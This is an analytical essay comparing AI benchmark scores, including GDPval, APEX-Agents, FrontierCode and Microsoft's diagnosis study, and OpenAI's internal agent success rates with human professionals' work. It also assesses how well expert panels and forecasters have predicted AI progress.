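The broadest head-to-head test is OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, from compliance officers to film editors. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay in each. Kan and colleagues rejected this kind of sampling for GDPx because they expect AI to earn most of its early revenue in a few fields.

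GDPval's 1,320 tasks come from the real work of professionals with at least four years of experience and an average of 14. Half of the tasks take a professional four hours or less, but the average is more than eight hours because a few take weeks. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and used these for its main results.

Each AI model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times. For each attempt, three judges from the relevant occupation compared the AI's work with the original professional's, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge rated the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

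In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 47.6%. Judges especially liked its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The judging was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

The rate then rose quickly. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI released in December 2025, won or tied 70.9% of comparisons, according to the news site AIgazine. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists April 2026 rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

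OpenAI's later announcements are harder to compare with these. Its *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports results on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, this version uses the same 220 tasks but compares models with one another, using human work only to anchor the scale. In October, the news site EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

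The GDPval-AA ratings show that models kept improving after April. GPT-5.6 Sol's Elo rating was 254 points higher than GPT-5.5's, so judges should prefer its work to GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 later led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*. However, these ratings compare models with each other, so they are only indirect evidence of how models compare with professionals.

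### Why 50% does not mean equal quality

A win-or-tie rate counts every tie in the AI's favour. If two equally good workers tie on 20% of tasks, each wins 40%, so each has a win-or-tie rate of 60%. An AI with a rate of 50% and the same share of ties would win only 30% of comparisons and lose 50%. The rate that corresponds to equal quality is therefore higher than 50%:

**win-or-tie rate at parity = 50% + (share of ties ÷ 2)**

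Disagreement between judges limits how high a model's win rate can go. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 71% of the time. If one piece of work is always better and every judge has the same chance of recognising it, 71% agreement implies that each judge is right about 82% of the time. Even a model that was better on every task would then win only about 82% of comparisons.

GPT-5.5's 84.9%, which includes ties, is already around that level. The calculation is rough, since judges presumably agree more when the difference in quality is obvious, but it is a good reason not to treat the missing 15 points as a measure of how much GPT-5.5 can still improve. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI designed for harder questions and greater accuracy, scored slightly lower, at 82.3%. GDPval was probably close to saturation by April 2026.

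The comparisons count a narrow loss the same as a catastrophic one, which is a more serious problem for employers. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more professionals to rate the severity of a sample of GPT-5's losses. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that GPT-5's work was usable but the professional's was better. About 29% of the losses were bad or catastrophic, and about 3% were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new judges thought GPT-5's work was better.

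GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so if the sample was typical, about 18% of all its work was unfit for use and about one piece in 55 was catastrophic. The average task cost $361 in professional wages. Even if GPT-5 were free and all its other work were usable, catastrophic mistakes costing an average of about $20,000 each would cancel the savings. The ratings cover only GPT-5's losses, so they don't show how often professionals make equally bad mistakes.

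If 3% of GPT-5.5's losses were also catastrophic, catastrophic losses would fall to about one task in 220. But a model could raise its win-or-tie rate by producing better-looking documents while making just as many dangerous mistakes.

An employer who can't tell in advance which results are bad has to check all of them. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task takes if a professional tries the AI once, reviews the result and redoes the work when it isn't good enough:

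**expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time**

The average task took a professional 404 minutes, and reviewing the AI's version took 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional, but its win rate was 39%, so the whole process, including redoing the work when the AI's version fell short, took about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the other figures stayed the same, GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9% would make the process about 2.3 times as fast as working without AI. Review would take up most of the remaining time, so making the AI more reliable would save more time than making it faster.

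### How Schrittwieser's forecast turned out

On 27 September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on AlphaGo at DeepMind, argued that AI progress was not stalling. The marketing news site PPC Land describes his argument as extrapolating exponential trends from several evaluations. He predicted that at least one model would match experts across many industries before the end of 2026.

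This prediction came true early on GDPval, where GPT-5.2 passed 50% within three months. Its lead over professionals doesn't depend on how GDPval counts ties. It lost 29.1% of comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless more than 41.8% were ties.

With an average of 70.9%, professionals could still have done better in many occupations. GPT-5.5's average allows far fewer such occupations. If all 44 occupations count equally, at most 13 could have rates below 50%, even if the model won or tied every comparison in the others. So the model had reached 50% in at least 31 occupations by April 2026, eight months before Schrittwieser's deadline.

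A straight line through the earlier scores would have underestimated later progress. Patwardhan and colleagues described the progress of OpenAI's models as roughly linear, with win rates rising from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 39% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Extended forward, that trend would reach 50% in February 2026 and only about 54% by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

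Schrittwieser therefore deserves credit for expecting rapid progress when others saw a slowdown, but the forecast was not a hard test of extrapolation because Claude Opus 4.1 was already within a few points of 50% and the deadline was 15 months away. The forecast also holds only for assignments like GDPval's, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

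Improvement on GDPval seems somewhat connected to how much businesses use AI. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes a study of 19 kinds of business department by OpenAI's Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar. Use of the leading models tended to grow faster in departments whose work GPT-5.6 had improved at more on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34, so GDPval gains explain about 12% of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

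### Tests with a pass mark

A model can win a GDPval comparison with work that no client would accept, as long as the professional's work was worse. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept, so a nearly finished project counts as a failure. This standard is closer to how freelancers get paid, but it makes gradual progress hard to see, because a model could go from finishing half of each project to finishing nine-tenths without raising its score.

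APEX-Agents applies a similarly strict rule to office work. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for the task (*Is Bash All You Need?*, 2026). Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, present 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The tasks take place in 33 simulated workplaces, each with its own files and software. A typical task is to review a contract or value a company in a spreadsheet.

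This rule can make a very good worker look mediocre. Suppose each task has ten criteria and a model meets each one 97% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass 74% of tasks. A professional who met each criterion 95% of the time would pass 60%.

In January 2026, the best model on APEX-Agents was Gemini 3 Flash, with 24.0%. By late September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 75.5% (±4.7 points) on *APEX Benchmarks*, the leaderboard run by Mercor, the company behind the test. Claude Opus 5.5 was close behind at 73.5%. Mercor has released a new version of the test since January, so some of the rise may not be due to better models.

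The best scores were lower on Mercor's similar tests for accounting and software engineering, where Claude Opus 5.5 led with 61.8% and 67.6%. Like GDPx, these leaderboards have no human scores, so the lower accounting score doesn't show that AI is further from matching accountants than lawyers or bankers. The accounting tasks might be harder for everyone. AI has already overtaken people on APEX-Agents if the invented professional above is realistic, but it is still behind if professionals pass 90% of the tasks.

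In software, FrontierCode uses the judgment of open-source maintainers, who review proposed changes to a project and merge the ones they accept into the official code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from the AI coding company Cognition, argues that models can already write correct code and that the question is now whether they write good code.

Each FrontierCode task gives an AI a real project and a description of one problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with a list of requirements written by maintainers. The change has to fix the problem, avoid breaking anything else, and follow the project's style and conventions.

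When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the benchmark's hardest tasks, 13.4%, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison. The two scores come from different versions, so the difference between them doesn't measure five months of progress.

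Maintainers also turn down changes from people, especially those who don't know the project, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean that AI is half as good as a programmer. To predict when AI will match competent programmers on FrontierCode, a forecaster would need to know how often those programmers meet the same requirements on the same tasks.

### Doctors and AI on the same cases

Microsoft's diagnosis study scored both an AI system called MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians on the same kind of simulated cases. They had to ask questions and order tests before reaching a diagnosis, instead of receiving all the facts at the start. *Science* published the results, and Microsoft AI described them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* in October 2026.

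On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The gap narrowed from 47 points to 33, mostly because the physicians did better.

The hard cases are a poor guide to when AI matches an ordinary doctor, because the journal publishes them partly for being unusual and a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist. An earlier Microsoft test used cases from the same journal, with similar results for the AI. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of them correctly. This was more than four times the physicians' rate, which was therefore about 21% at most. The test included 304 cases and 21 American and British doctors, according to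 The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

The emergency cases are much closer to ordinary practice, and a 33-point lead is too large to blame on a slightly unlucky choice of doctors. The simulation may still put physicians at a disadvantage, because in a real emergency department they can see and examine the patient and ask a colleague. The study is good evidence that AI has surpassed generalists at diagnosing patients from written cases, but diagnosis is only one of the task families in a doctor's job, and much of the work in an emergency department is treatment.

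### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | What counts as success | Best score and date | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A judge rates the AI's work as good as a professional's or better | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | Work by professionals with 14 years' experience on average |
| APEX-Agents | The work meets every criterion | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5, September 2026) | Criteria set by bankers, consultants and lawyers |
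| FrontierCode 2.0 | A maintainer would merge the change | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | The maintainers' requirements |
| Microsoft's emergency cases | The diagnosis is correct | 80% (MAI-DxO, October 2026) | Generalist physicians, who scored 47% |

The occupation with the lowest score in the table is not necessarily the one where AI is weakest. The grading alone could explain much of the difference between GDPval and APEX-Agents. If an AI and a lawyer both forget a clause in a contract, the AI can still win GDPval's side-by-side comparison, but both would fail an APEX-Agents checklist that includes the clause. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) also points out that GDPval emphasises the quality of the finished product, whereas APEX-Agents focuses on sustained work across many files and programs.

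The choice of judge also affects the results. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an AI judge that agreed with human judges 66% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 71% of the time. That is good enough for a quick estimate of an average, but a small bias towards AI-written work could shift every score in the same direction. Human judges may also be biased if they recognise a model's style.

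On GDPval in 2025, models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Few of GDPval's tasks take weeks, so its average is relatively weak evidence of how well models handle projects that long.

AI also does worse when it has to work out for itself what the task requires. GDPval's instructions normally cover where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length by removing much of this information, GPT-5's win rate fell. A professional with years in the job already knows most of what the full instructions contain. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people or on a company's private software, so it tests AI under unusually favourable conditions.

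The choice of professionals, by contrast, makes the comparison harder for the AI. OpenAI recruited people with a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility, who are probably better than the median member of their occupation. These professionals also based the tasks on their own work, so they knew exactly what each task was for. An AI that matches them on these tasks probably does them better than an ordinary expert given the same instructions.

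Of these designs, Microsoft's emergency cases come closest to a comparison with everyday experts. The physicians are generalists, the cases are fairly typical, and both sides have a measured score. But they cover only one skill in one occupation. GDPval is a better basis for a forecast about many occupations, though its human standard is too high and its instructions are too complete.

Researchers could fix the first of GDPval's problems without writing any new tasks. They could give the existing tasks to professionals of ordinary ability and have judges compare the results with the original experts' work. If these professionals won or tied 35% of the time, AI would have matched them on GDPval by April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which had a win rate of 35.2%. That was eight months before GPT-5.2 passed 50%, and before OpenAI published the test.

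## How AI performs on real work compared with tests

Until recently, forecasters had little data on how AI agents handle ordinary work, which often lacks the clear instructions and grading of a test. AI companies have begun to publish such data, because their staff now give agents work every day.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers assign

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how coding agents affect the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed researchers' tasks without human intervention.

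| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier post in the series, describes the original method. OpenAI studied how everyone in its research organisation used coding agents, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. An AI classifier judged whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Task lengths were estimates of how long a person would take, whereas METR timed people on most of its original tasks. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so the November figures can't be read as a continuation of the September trend.

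If the new method still works roughly this way, the success rates are probably too high. A classifier can accept work that a researcher later rewrites, and researchers may often have given up on the tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Agents also contribute to many long tasks that they can't finish alone. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce that month that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, and the 35% in the table counts only what agents did without that direction.

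The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). A single date for when AI will match human experts at "AI research" would be wrong for both kinds of work.

Researchers value the agents despite these failure rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. However, *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) notes that researchers' use of coding tools had grown by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. OpenAI's September post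 names computing power as one limit on research progress, so a shortage of chips may explain this better than poor agents do.

### How far benchmarks run ahead

On 21 November, Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon Naam infers from benchmarks is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times the figure in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

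Naam also compares both companies' internal 80% horizons with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. These are close, but that is only reassuring if both companies estimate human time and judge success in similar ways.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Fitting METR's curve to the two October rates, placed at the logarithmic midpoints of their bands (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios.

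OpenAI's ratio of 33 is about five doublings (log₂ 33). If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach a given horizon on OpenAI's real work about 18 months after reaching it on benchmarks. For Google, with a ratio of 41, the delay would be about 19 months. If doubling takes seven months, the delay for OpenAI would be almost three years.

The delay is the same for every task length only if the ratio of benchmark horizons to real-work horizons stays constant, and Naam argues that it is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If the real-work horizon starts at 12 minutes and doubles every seven months, while the benchmark horizon starts at 33 times that and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the delay would be three years for tasks that take a working day and more than four years for tasks that take a working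 month.

The rates in the table only weakly support a growing ratio. The same fit puts the 50% horizon at 51 minutes in March, so it doubled about every five months until October. That is slower than doubling every 3.6 months, and if the difference continued, the ratio would nearly double every year. The 80% horizon seems to have barely moved, from 13 minutes to 16, but small changes in the completion rate would shift this result. If agents had completed 34% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimate would be 20 minutes, and with 36% it would be 13.

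### Whether the gap is as large as it looks

One reply to Naam is that employees give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate and make progress look slower than it is. OpenAI cautions that the tasks may have changed. But as The Rundown AI points out, researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the success rate. These possible changes make the rate of progress uncertain. Researchers presumably keep some work that they expect agents to fail at, so the estimate of the current horizon is more likely to be too long than too short.

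OpenAI's time estimates are a bigger problem for the comparison. METR timed newcomers to each project, while an OpenAI researcher may know the code well. If the estimates assume that knowledge, a "one-hour" task at OpenAI might count as several hours on METR's scale. The estimates may also be poor. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) notes that a model estimated the human times in a separate OpenAI study of Codex, its coding agent. If OpenAI's tasks were four times as long on METR's scale as OpenAI estimated, the ratio would fall from 33 to about eight and the delay from 18 months to 11. However, a forecast about matching experienced staff should use the time an insider needs.

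Naam estimates the benchmark side of the ratio by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons, and some of the results look too high. With the ratio between horizons that METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of more than 250 hours. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the same ratio gives an 80% horizon of about four hours, which is 20 times OpenAI's internal figure instead of 133 or 33 times. The delay would then be about 16 months.

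Critics also objected that some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible, since a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that nobody could fix. METR's contractors, by contrast, completed most of its original tasks. If 10% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 26 minutes instead of 16, which would shorten the delay by only two or three months.

Anthropic's agents might be far ahead of OpenAI's and Google's, but Naam had little or no comparable data from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

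None of these replies comes close to removing the gap. Even with METR's measurement instead of Naam's and a fourfold correction to the human times, the ratio is still about five, which means a delay of eight months. If the ratio holds steady, it seems reasonable to add eight to 18 months to dates forecast from benchmarks for AI research. Estimating the delay for other occupations would require data on those occupations.

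### Code that passes its tests

Part of the gap comes from benchmarks' criteria for a finished task. METR (2025) tested agents on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis. Each issue had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR scored the agents' code twice, once with automatic tests written by the people who made the original fixes and once by manual review.

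Performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole. The study can't show precisely how large the drop would be elsewhere, because each issue counts for almost six percentage points and most of the issues come from a single project. METR has also found that maintainers would reject many code changes that pass automatic tests. Models have improved since, but the best score on FrontierCode 2.0, which judges code by maintainers' standards, was still below 50% in November 2026.

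Even a moderate rejection rate greatly shortens a time horizon. Suppose reviewers reject a third of the changes that pass the tests. For reviewers to accept half of a model's work, the model would have to pass the tests on 75% of tasks. On a curve like that of Claude Opus 4.6, it would do so only on tasks about a sixth as long as those it passes half the time. That is a loss of 2.6 doublings, or more than nine months of progress at the fast pace. The model would have no 80% horizon, because reviewers would accept at most two-thirds of its work however short the tasks were.

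### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argued in February that benchmarks are poor guides to whether AI can take over a job. Its main example is GDPval, on which GPT-5.2 had matched professionals while AI's effect on the economy remained small. According to the post, the problem is that benchmarks must be run quickly and regularly, which restricts them to clean tasks with a definite end.

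The economic evidence is weak because GPT-5.2 had been out for only two months, and employers need longer than that to reorganise work. GDPval's human judging also takes time, but the point that test tasks are cleaner than real work is much stronger, given the kinds of work GDPval leaves out.

An Epoch AI post proposes giving up some rigour for realism. People would pick tasks they do at work, check whether AI's version is good enough to use, and repeat this regularly. The author tried it with three tasks, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each with the best agents of the time.

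| Task | What the AI produced | Chance of success by end of 2026 | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a web interface for an economic model | A working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about supplied data | A readable draft with so many small errors that rewriting it seemed easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish an article on two websites | The main text on one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

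The publishing task takes the author about two hours and is mostly tedious copying, but the agents did very badly at it. They had to operate websites by looking at the screen, and for that kind of computer use METR had found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. A five-hour horizon shrinks to three minutes if it is 100 times shorter. So a task that almost any office worker can do may be further from automation than a longer programming task.

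Part of the forecast for the web interface is already out of date. The author expected AI to handle tasks that take a person about one day by the end of 2026, with a 50% success rate, and guessed that the interface would take a person several days. In November, METR reported a time horizon of about a working week, which makes the interface look much more feasible. But Hong's tests that month show that AI with longer horizons was not yet good enough for Epoch AI to accept as a colleague.

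Even if AI succeeded at all three tasks, it would not automate the author's job, because people move to the work that AI does badly. For example, if Claude wrote better podcast questions than Epoch AI's staff, the staff could concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. The author concludes that forecasts which reduce a job to one task usually give dates that are too early.

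The exercise is limited evidence because one person chose deliberately difficult tasks and judged the results knowing that an AI had produced them. Epoch AI wants people in many occupations to repeat it, which would broaden the range of tasks. To forecast when AI will match an ordinary expert, they would also need to give the same tasks to an ordinary colleague and judge both results without knowing which was the AI's.

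### Missing context, reliability and unclear goals

An agent that does well on tests may fail at work because it lacks background knowledge that an employee has. It may also be unreliable at things it can sometimes do, or have no clear definition of a good result. Forecasters need to know how much each cause matters, because developers may solve some of these problems sooner than others.

GDPval provides the most direct evidence that context matters, because GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed background from its instructions. Epoch AI's article suggests that supplying context solves only some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had the data and could read earlier articles, and the author gave it about 40 comments over two rounds. It added the missing graphs and links, but the text still contained many inaccuracies and unexplained terms.

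OpenAI's data on interventions are harder to interpret. A researcher may step in to correct a mistake the agent should not have made or to explain something it had no way of knowing, and the published totals don't separate the two.

The eightfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in OpenAI's data could arise because agents are inconsistent, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing at the same task, or because they always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others of the same length. GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of METR's tasks near its horizon, which suggests that inconsistency explains only some of the failures.

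Even rare failures can cause serious problems. While ChatGPT worked on the footnotes, Epoch AI's author saw the cursor hover over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. An agent that might press such a button needs supervision, which takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its November tests of judgment suggest the same. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

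OpenAI's researchers likewise criticised their agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. High-level planning was only a tiny share of the agents' output up to August, though this may be because researchers prefer to do it themselves.

It is also harder to predict when AI will cope with unclear goals than with the other two causes. The Epoch AI author found writing an article easier than building the web interface, but expected AI to take about a year longer to master the writing. Companies struggle to train AI to write well because good writing is hard to measure, and the author saw no clear trend to extrapolate.

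## What expert panels and forecasters predict, and how they have scored

When there is no trend to extrapolate, forecasters can ask well-informed people to estimate a probability from everything they know. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this since summer 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers a new set of questions every month.

The panel's experts know about AI or its effects, and most are not computer scientists. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The same wave included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The institute weights the public's answers to represent the US population.

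For a question about a date, each panelist gives the year by which they see a 50% chance of the event, and LEAP reports the median of those years. A median of 2030 means that half of the group chose 2030 or earlier. The median leaves out a lot of uncertainty, because panelists disagree with one another and each is also unsure of their own forecast. Disagreement between panelists and individual uncertainty each account for about half of the total variation, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

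The wording of a question can change what the answers mean. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had reported these percentages as the probabilities of the three scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* sets out why that is wrong. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% for "rapid" despite seeing no chance of it. The institute has since corrected its report.

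### Dates from the spring of 2026

LEAP asked about timelines in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more? | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
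| What will the longest 80% time horizon be at the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| If AGI arrives before 2100, in what year? | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |

The experts' two answers about time horizons imply very different rates of progress. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching 3.4 hours by December would take one doubling every seven months, which is METR's long-run pace. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 more doublings, which at the same pace would happen by autumn 2027. The experts' date of mid-2030 implies that the doubling time suddenly rises to almost three years. Even the superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a doubling time of about 15 months.

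Some panelists may expect progress to slow, or doubt that METR will have enough long tasks to measure such a horizon. Others may have answered quickly without comparing the two questions. Without a specific reason to expect that much of a slowdown, the 2030 date looks too late for this kind of task.

The AGI question has a much higher bar. LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. LEAP fixes the human baseline at 2025 performance, so it won't rise as people get better tools.

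Experts gave an 80% chance that AGI will happen, and their median date of 2050 assumes that it does. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% around 2057. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. They are also a poor guide to when AI will match ordinary experts, since it could do so in most occupations long before it beats the top tenth in every one.

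The institute's next two reports, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, cover harms and benefits, so the spring figures are the panel's latest timeline forecasts.

The Metaculus community expects AGI much sooner. In February 2026, its median forecast was about 2031, with a 25% chance by 2027, according to *AGI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus defines AGI differently, however. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a single system must withstand expert questioning designed to expose it as a machine, show expertise in many fields and control a robot well enough to assemble a car. The February median for a separate, easier question about "weakly general AI" was about 2027.

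### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters made forecasts on a set of 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose outcomes are known. Four of those were about AI benchmarks, and both the experts and the superforecasters had thought the actual results unlikely.

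| What AI achieved | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One unlikely event doesn't prove a forecaster wrong, but four are hard to attribute to luck. The four results weren't independent, because the same improvement in language models produced them all. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. Even if the results were as closely linked as possible, that chance would be only 2.3%. It is fairer to count this as one large mistake about the pace of AI than as four separate ones.

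The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favors such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the extended trend. These results are a good reason to report medians, and to be suspicious when a panel's date is far from the trend without an explanation.

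### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A group that followed AI more closely did better. AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, asked its followers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 who answered were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Half of them thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the outcomes:

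| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human experts' score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, but it was also above the maximum achievable score, which OpenAI's later audit implied was about 84%. Forecasts for the other four tests were about right or too low.

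AI passed LEAP's forecasts for similar tests much sooner. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compares its forecasts and his own with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He says he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI was at 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI had reached 53% a year before that.

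Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. Months earlier, the AI Digest group had predicted 40% for the end of 2025, so a better forecast seems to have been possible with the information people had at the time.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older one, so he often chose a number halfway between the two. He also misread small gains at low scores. On the S-curve that links ability to score, a rise from 2% to 4% takes almost as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as much as a rise from 10% to 12%.

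LEAP's forecast of the 80% time horizon was out of date almost immediately. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two medians. Todd dates the crossing to April, so many panelists may have been predicting something that had already happened.

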